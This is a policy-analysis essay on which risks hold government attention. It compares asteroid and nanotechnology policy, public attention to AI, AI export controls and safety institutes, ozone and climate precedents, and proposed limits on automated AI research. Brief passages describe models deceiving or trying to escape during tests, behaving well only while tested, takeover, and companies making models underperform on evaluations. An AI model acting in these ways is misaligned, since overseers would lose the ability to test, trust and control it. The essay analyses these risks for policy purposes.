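| Recurring indicator | Yes: close approaches, and the share of asteroids found | No |
| Agency with a budget | Yes: NASA's search programme | No: the money paid for developing nanotechnology |
| Statute | Yes, from 2005 | Barely: one study |
| Organised constituency | Small but steady: astronomers | Mostly on the other side |
| Low partisanship | Yes | Yes |
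| Costs not on one powerful industry | Yes: taxpayers paid | No: limits would have hit researchers and companies |

Low partisanship was clearly not enough to sustain attention, since neither fear divided the parties and only the concern about asteroids lasted. A statute was not essential at the start either, because the asteroid search ran for seven years before Congress set the 140-metre goal. The American government spent far more on nanotechnology than on asteroids, but it paid nanotechnologists to build things and astronomers to look for the danger. An agency probably sustains attention to a risk only if finding that risk is part of its job.

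A simpler explanation for the contrast is that asteroids do hit the Earth, while few scientists believed in grey goo. Astronomers had a recurring indicator because they had asteroids to count. Agreement among experts may therefore have produced several of the features in the table, so it is a possible seventh predictor. Catastrophic AI risk falls between the two cases, because several of the field's most eminent scientists take it seriously but have no agreed way to measure how likely it is.

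### Public attention to AI

If voters stayed interested in the subject, politicians would have a reason to return to it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether public attention to AI precedes attention in Congress. The data, from 2017 to 2019, consist of 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff counted the messages and articles by week and used keywords to sort them into economic, ethical and geopolitical themes.

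One set of models compared two groups within the same week, after allowing for trends that might make unrelated series rise together. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, Congress sent about 1.5 more messages about AI that week, or 22 per cent more than its baseline. The reverse effect was only 2.4 per cent. A second model included all three groups and looked at the two previous weeks. For Congress, it had this form:

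C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N stand for the attention of Congress, the public and the newspaper in week t. If the p terms improve the prediction after the model accounts for Congress's own past attention and the news, public attention comes before congressional attention. The p terms did improve the prediction, and public attention explained 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention.

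In the same-week models, public messages about innovation were associated with a 20 per cent rise in similar messages from Congress (p = 0.015). For ethics the rise was 13 per cent, but it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.149). The two estimates are close and Congress sent few messages on either theme, so these results do not prove that the public influences Congress less on ethics than on innovation.

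Even so, the share of Congress's AI messages that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share never went much above 8 per cent. Legislators evidently do not need public pressure to take up an issue. But people who use an AI hashtag are not typical voters, the data end three years before ChatGPT, and a two-week lag cannot show what makes attention last for years.

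Surveys suggest that the public is worried about AI but does not rank it high among its concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Its own survey, conducted in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey predates Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is a poor guide to how voters rank AI in late 2026.

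In October 2025 the same researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

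Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They work for organisations that favour this strategy, and their experiment supports only part of it. Forced choices can show which message is stronger, but not whether any of them would get someone to act. The experiment also used only three messages per theme, so one badly received message lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. In their focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter.

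The 2026 midterm campaign was consistent with the ranking, since candidates talked about jobs, children and electricity bills. That kind of attention may not help with catastrophic risk, because a legislator can respond to worried parents with a law on chatbots for children that doesn't regulate the most powerful models.

### Scoring the AI measures

The table applies the six predictors to four measures as they stood in January 2025, when President Trump took office. "Yes" counts as 1, "partly" as ½ and "no" as 0. A constituency here means people who would lose something if the measure ended, not everyone who approves of it.

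| Predictor | Chip export controls | Order 14110's reporting duty | AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring indicator | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Agency with a budget | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Statute | No | No | Yes | No |
| Organised constituency | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Low partisanship | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Costs not on one powerful industry | No | No | Partly | Yes |
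| **Total** | **2½** | **½** | **4** | **3½** |
| What happened | Weakened: the chip limit remains, but officials approve some sales above it | Revoked | Took effect on time | Survived under new names |

Some of these ratings need explaining. Smuggling cases and new Chinese chips regularly drew attention to the export controls, and the institutes had begun testing successive models. The bureau that enforced the controls and would have collected the reports was short of money. American AI companies stood to gain if the controls left their Chinese rivals with fewer chips. European copyright holders gained from the AI Act's rules on training data. The Act's heaviest duties fell mainly on American companies, which had less political influence in Brussels than in Washington.

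The totals rank the four measures by how well they survived, but this proves very little. Four items can come in 24 orders, so a random score without ties would produce the right one about 4 per cent of the time. A false match is more likely than that, because anyone filling in the table now already knows what happened. The ranking would also change if the two "partly" ratings for the AI Act became "no", which would lower its total to 3, below that of the institutes.

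Testing each predictor separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that all six were useless and matched each measure's survival or failure by the toss of a coin. Any one of them would fit all four cases with a probability of 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the six would do so is:

1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 0.32

The four cases are also not independent, because one president decided the fate of the order, the export controls and the American institute. The AI Act never faced a comparable change of government, so its survival may be due to a friendlier political climate as well as its legal form.

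The reporting duty and the American safety institute make the most useful comparison. The Biden administration announced them within two days of each other, and neither had its own statute. Trump could have ended both without Congress but ended only the duty. The Republican platform had promised to revoke the order, whereas the institute had staff, imposed nothing on companies and could do national security work that the new administration wanted. The export controls also outlasted the duty, probably because both parties supported them. Cost to industry does not explain that difference, since reporting cost companies far less than losing sales to China.

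The institute's survival mattered when attention came back. In 2026 the administration already had an office that could test models for dangerous abilities, so the June draft and the SAFE AI Act could give it new powers instead of creating a new agency. The reporting duty left no staff behind, only a threshold that later laws and bills copied.

A fairer test would rate measures before anyone knows whether they will last. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, has no statute behind it and depends on companies that could lose interest. California's SB 53 is a statute, and its incident reports could become a recurring indicator. The six predictors therefore suggest that SB 53 will last longer than the Accord, unless Congress overrides it.

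## Risks that arrive without a policy solution

Most of the AI measures that governments adopted after 2022 deal with things officials could already count or test, such as chips, training operations and a model's skill at hacking. The fear that AI systems will design their own successors and escape human control dates from 1965, but a federal bill to limit the pace of such development appeared only in late 2026. Long before modern AI, political scientists had an argument that would explain the delay:

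1. Officials can pay serious attention to only a few problems at a time.
2. They choose problems they think they can do something about.
3. A danger with no workable solution therefore remains a condition, something people put up with, however grave it is.

If the argument is sound, advocates cannot get a government to act just by proving that a danger is serious.

### Why officials prefer solvable problems

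Few researchers dispute that attention is scarce, and Brookings treats this as a basic difficulty for policymakers everywhere. The scarcity mostly affects the leaders whose time is needed to pass a new law. Only a danger that already has an agency can go without leaders' attention for years. NASA's asteroid office, for example, carries on whether or not any senator is thinking about asteroids.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (2018) made the classic case for preferring solvable problems in *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, first published in 1979. He argued that a difficulty becomes a problem only when someone can suggest what to do about it. He considered being unable to go to Mars a longing, not a problem. But his standard for a solution was modest. B. Guy Peters, who introduces the reissue, draws the lesson that policies seldom solve problems and at best make them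 less bad. By that standard, an official needs only a measure that would probably reduce the danger from AI, not a method for making AI safe.

Kingdon's own claim was also milder than the argument above. He distinguished the subjects that officials take seriously from the shorter list of subjects up for a decision. A worrying indicator or a change of government can make officials take a subject seriously, but a subject rarely comes up for a decision without a proposal attached. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 fits this distinction. Its signatories recognised that a failure of control over AI could cause catastrophic harm, although nobody had offered them a remedy. They had no proposal to decide on and adopted no rules.

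A good solution doesn't guarantee attention either. Engineers know how to make buildings safer in earthquakes, but May (1991), in *Addressing public risks*, found that the American public was generally aware of the danger and indifferent to it. *Quaking in their boots?* compares West Coast adults' beliefs about their chance of experiencing a major earthquake with the actual hazard where they lived. It concludes that many people demand little from officials because they misjudge how likely such an earthquake is.

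*Reconsidering Policy Design* (May, 1991) places policies on a scale from those with an interested public to those without one. Earthquake safety is near the end without one. The federal government wants to prevent damage because it pays for disaster relief, but the work falls to local governments and property owners, who have other priorities. After two decades of research on such hazards, May reported in *Policy Design and Implementation Perspectives* that there were large gaps between policies on paper and in practice. He also found that governments choose which catastrophes to prepare for according to the politics of past disasters, not by comparing likely losses. Both findings are bad news for people worried about AI. Many voters tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of it, but few have organised around the issue, and no such disaster has happened.

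### Ozone and climate change

Ozone depletion is the usual example of a danger that governments dealt with because a solution was available. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in spray cans and refrigerators and to clean electronics, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Cheap substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans were already on sale, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

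DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes by the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply them in about five years if there was a market. The next year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs by 1999. By the time companies began selling the most important substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, around 1991, governments had already decided to phase CFCs out completely.

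For several major uses, the agreement preceded the substitutes and helped create the market for them. But the negotiators had good evidence that substitutes were possible, and they had a policy lever, because a small number of companies made CFCs and officials could count the output in tonnes. A government can cap production before anyone knows how industry will manage without the product.

Climate change is harder to reconcile with the claim that an unsolved danger stays a condition rather than becoming a policy problem, because it has held attention for over 35 years without an adequate solution. Governments set up a scientific panel on it in 1988 and signed a treaty in 1992. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

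Climate policy always had a unit of measurement and a lever, and Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990. Stronger measures mostly passed Kingdon's test of technical feasibility but failed his tests of cost and political support. Weak measures also made stronger ones easier. German subsidies created a market for solar panels after 2000, Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, and the price of panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. Governments can evidently start with an inadequate solution and improve it through use. However, this took decades in climate policy, and AI developers may not give governments that long.

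### Acting on a forecast

DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* studies dangers like these, which people expect to do most of their harm in the future. It calls them anticipatory problems and examines nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming. The prospect of catastrophe can cause such intense concern that governments sometimes act before a disaster. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and Congress approved $3.8 billion the next month, although the H5N1 bird flu virus had then killed fewer than a hundred people worldwide. Officials had a count of cases to follow, and they could spend the money on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Funding on this scale is not typical. Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster* quotes DeLeo's complaint that the public asks officials to help stave off threats, but legislators leave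 them without the money and means to prepare.

Governments sometimes act without knowing what would work. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) argue in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that Kingdon's framework overlooks this. They imagine a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows the cause, whether the rise will last or which districts it threatens. Later, when there are data, people argue over whether to build walls or stop building houses. Kingdon's framework suits this later stage, when people have too much information and several ways to interpret it, but not the early stage, when they have too little.

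When a risk arrives without a policy solution, nobody can judge whether a proposal is technically feasible, so officials choose by their values and by what they expect the public to support. They may borrow a measure from another field or restrict the new technology until they know more, as the European Community did with genetically modified crops. Hemesath and Wenzelburger call such measures "ad-hoc solutions". They also expect trusted experts to be unusually persuasive at this stage, because nobody has the facts to contradict them. That would help explain the influence of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023, when neither could say how likely a catastrophe was.

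The theory is still mostly argument, as its authors admit, and it leaves much open. According to the theory, politicians act when looking cautious seems less risky than ignoring the subject, which fits Britain's 2023 summit and its refusal to regulate equally well. But the theory corrects the original argument on an important point, since the lack of a solution may only change the kind of measure a government adopts.

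### How the available levers select the risks

Nikolaos Zahariadis, who extended Kingdon's framework, described two ways of joining problems to solutions, and Hemesath and Wenzelburger use the same distinction. In consequential coupling, officials have a problem and look for a solution. In doctrinal coupling, they or their advisers have a favoured solution and look for a problem that justifies it. The American chip controls had elements of both, since officials already worried about China and analysts had identified the chokepoint in the supply chain.

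People who start from a policy lever have a reason to describe the danger in terms that suit it. As a result, the AI risks that get into law are the ones that existing levers fit, whether or not they are the most serious. The table compares five risks on the conditions that must be met for a policy lever to work.

| Risk | What officials could measure | Who would have to comply | Closest existing lever |
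|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Whether a model helps a novice with the steps towards a weapon | AI developers and companies that make DNA to order | Tests before release; screening of DNA orders |
| Cyber misuse | Whether a model can break into a test network | AI developers and owners of important networks | Tests before release; security rules |
| Loss of control | Deception or escape during tests | AI developers | Incident reports; checks on models used inside the company |
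| Accumulative risk | Each harm separately, but not their combined effect | Many industries and agencies | Separate laws on each harm |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps the share of income or decisions left to people | Almost everyone who uses AI | Tax, labour and election laws written for other purposes |

Biological and cyber misuse suit existing levers because they resemble crimes that governments already try to prevent, with an attacker, a victim and a responsible agency. A tester can also learn something definite by asking a model to do the task. Loss of control is only partly testable. A developer can check whether a model lies or tries to escape, but a model that recognises a test may behave well until it ends, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ordinary product. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed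 to be in a test.

The last two risks in the table hardly fit at all. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions slowly weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Bales (2025) describes a similar path in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that no single government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Even then, he argues, harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could worsen one another and add up to a catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

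Interaction creates a specific problem for regulators. Suppose cyberattacks alone would do 10 units of harm and disinformation alone would do 10, but together they would do 50 because people could not find out which services were safe. If the disinformation is going to happen anyway, preventing the cyberattacks saves:

50 − 10 = 40

An agency that looks only at cyberattacks would put the benefit at 10 and might reject a rule well worth its cost. These numbers are invented, and part of the difficulty is that nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But governments can reduce each harm under existing laws without first agreeing that the total could be catastrophic.

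Gradual disempowerment, a term from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, means that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces their work and judgement. This could happen without any AI system escaping human control or breaking a law. A company that automates a department and a ministry that lets software decide claims may each be acting sensibly, so a regulator would find no offender and no incident to report.

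Recent American bills are consistent with a selection effect. The June 2026 draft that would have replaced California's law left out models that deceive their developers to escape control, and two of the three bills pending in December do not deal directly with AI that improves itself. But hacking was also the danger with the most evidence, so a careful official might have started there anyway. Compute thresholds are a better example of a policy lever that stayed in use after it stopped matching the danger. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 still used one to define a frontier model, although more efficient training had already made such thresholds unreliable.

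### Automated AI research and the attempt to build a lever

Advocates can explain clearly what they fear from automated AI research, but they have no policy lever to address it. If AI systems do most of the research, each generation may arrive faster than the last, and people may have too little time to test one before it helps build the next.

For six decades after Good's 1965 warning, no government had a way to limit automated AI research. The March 2023 pause letter targeted all training above the level of GPT-4, not automated research in particular. By 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies each named AI research abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. These policies helped define the danger, but each company chose its own tests and could change them.

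In their July 2026 letter, the employees took the unusual step of admitting that the solution did not exist and asking the US government to support an international effort to build one. The monitoring bill written in response could supply the missing indicator. By December, the draft SAFE AI Act included a clause on limiting capability growth.

A pace limit needs a quantity and a period, and the obvious quantity does not work well. What a developer can achieve depends roughly on effective compute (E), which is physical computing power (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A):

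E = C × A

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer that buys no new chips still increases E sixfold in a year. If automated research fits two years of such progress into one, E grows 36-fold (6 × 6) with the same chips. A limit on the number of chips would therefore be weakest in the situation the letter's signatories fear. It would still have some effect, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. A limit on the computing power used for research might do more, but inspectors would have to distinguish experiments from everything else running in a data centre.

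Regulators could limit the growth in test scores instead. But most tests stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, and a company close to its limit would have a reason to make its model do badly. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This avoids some of these problems because a waiting period is easy to measure. Officials would still have to decide which models are much stronger and find out whether a company had begun using one early, which would be very hard without evaluators inside the company. An American limit might also move the research abroad, which is a good reason for the international effort the letter requests.

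Congress has previously ordered an industry to meet a standard that nobody yet knew how to meet. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 told carmakers to cut two major pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about five years. The companies protested and won delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. That precedent supports acting before the technology is ready, but officials could already measure the grams of pollutant a car emitted per mile, whereas for AI Congress would also be asking an agency to invent the measurement.

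The pacing clause appeared in a draft bill before anyone had shown that it was feasible. Hemesath and Wenzelburger would expect much the same when officials see a danger but lack a finished proposal. It is harder to say whether such a clause can pass, because a company can now object that Congress does not know what it is limiting.

### What advocates can do without a solution

Anton Leicht favoured building institutions first over regulating early. An agency with technical staff can develop measurements, and the American testing centre already existed when the White House became interested in 2026. But an agency's staff may study what they can test and what the current government values, which would strengthen the selection effect. Governments can also use a new institute as an excuse for delay. Rishi Sunak announced Britain's in the same speech in which he declined to rush into regulation.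 Better evidence may not bring agreement either, since Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect people to organise around rival interpretations once there is more evidence to interpret.

Another option is to prepare proposals for a crisis, as gabsherm recommends. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. The example shows that this approach can work, but also that legislators in a crisis can pass measures they had good reasons to resist. In 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records under that law. The type of crisis also matters, since a cyberattack would probably lead to rules about cyberattacks, whatever else advocates had drafted.

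The plan also assumes that the first disaster will leave people able to respond. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) observed that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened, and that reacting is no longer enough when a society faces difficulties it could not recover from. Permanent loss of control would be such a difficulty, so waiting for a crisis makes sense only if a smaller one is likely to come first.

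Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers should agree on measures without agreeing on reasons. They take the idea from constitutional scholars, who call it an "incompletely theorized agreement". Both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, for instance, one to protect elections now and the other to keep society able to make good decisions later. Stix and Maas contrast the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences with the nanotechnology researchers who quarrelled in public in 2003. These cases suggest that experts have more influence when they are united, but they don't show that unity lasts when people have different reasons for it.

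An agreement between people with different goals can break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. People who feared China and people who feared powerful AI could both support the chip controls until 2025, when a president who wanted a trade deal relaxed them. Such an agreement can also end a debate that might have led to a better policy, or shrink to a vague principle, such as that companies should develop AI responsibly, which commits nobody to anything. Whittlestone adds that a measure justified by a second goal must actually serve that goal. Using AI to speed up vaccine development would meet this condition, since vaccines are useful whether or not anyone ever engineers a pathogen with AI.

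Reporting duties are the most common stopgap when a risk has no policy solution. They cost little and can produce the indicator needed for a stronger rule. Disclosure sometimes changes behaviour by itself. A 1986 American law required factories to disclose their toxic chemical releases, and over the next decade or so, reported releases of the chemicals it first covered fell by almost half, partly because companies changed how they estimated them.

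But a reporting duty can easily become symbolic policy, which reassures people without changing what anyone does. The public may believe that the government is controlling the danger, and legislators may lose interest in a stronger law. The risk is greatest when officials keep the reports confidential, because neighbours and journalists cannot use them as they used the factories' figures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law gives the officials who read them no power to stop that use.
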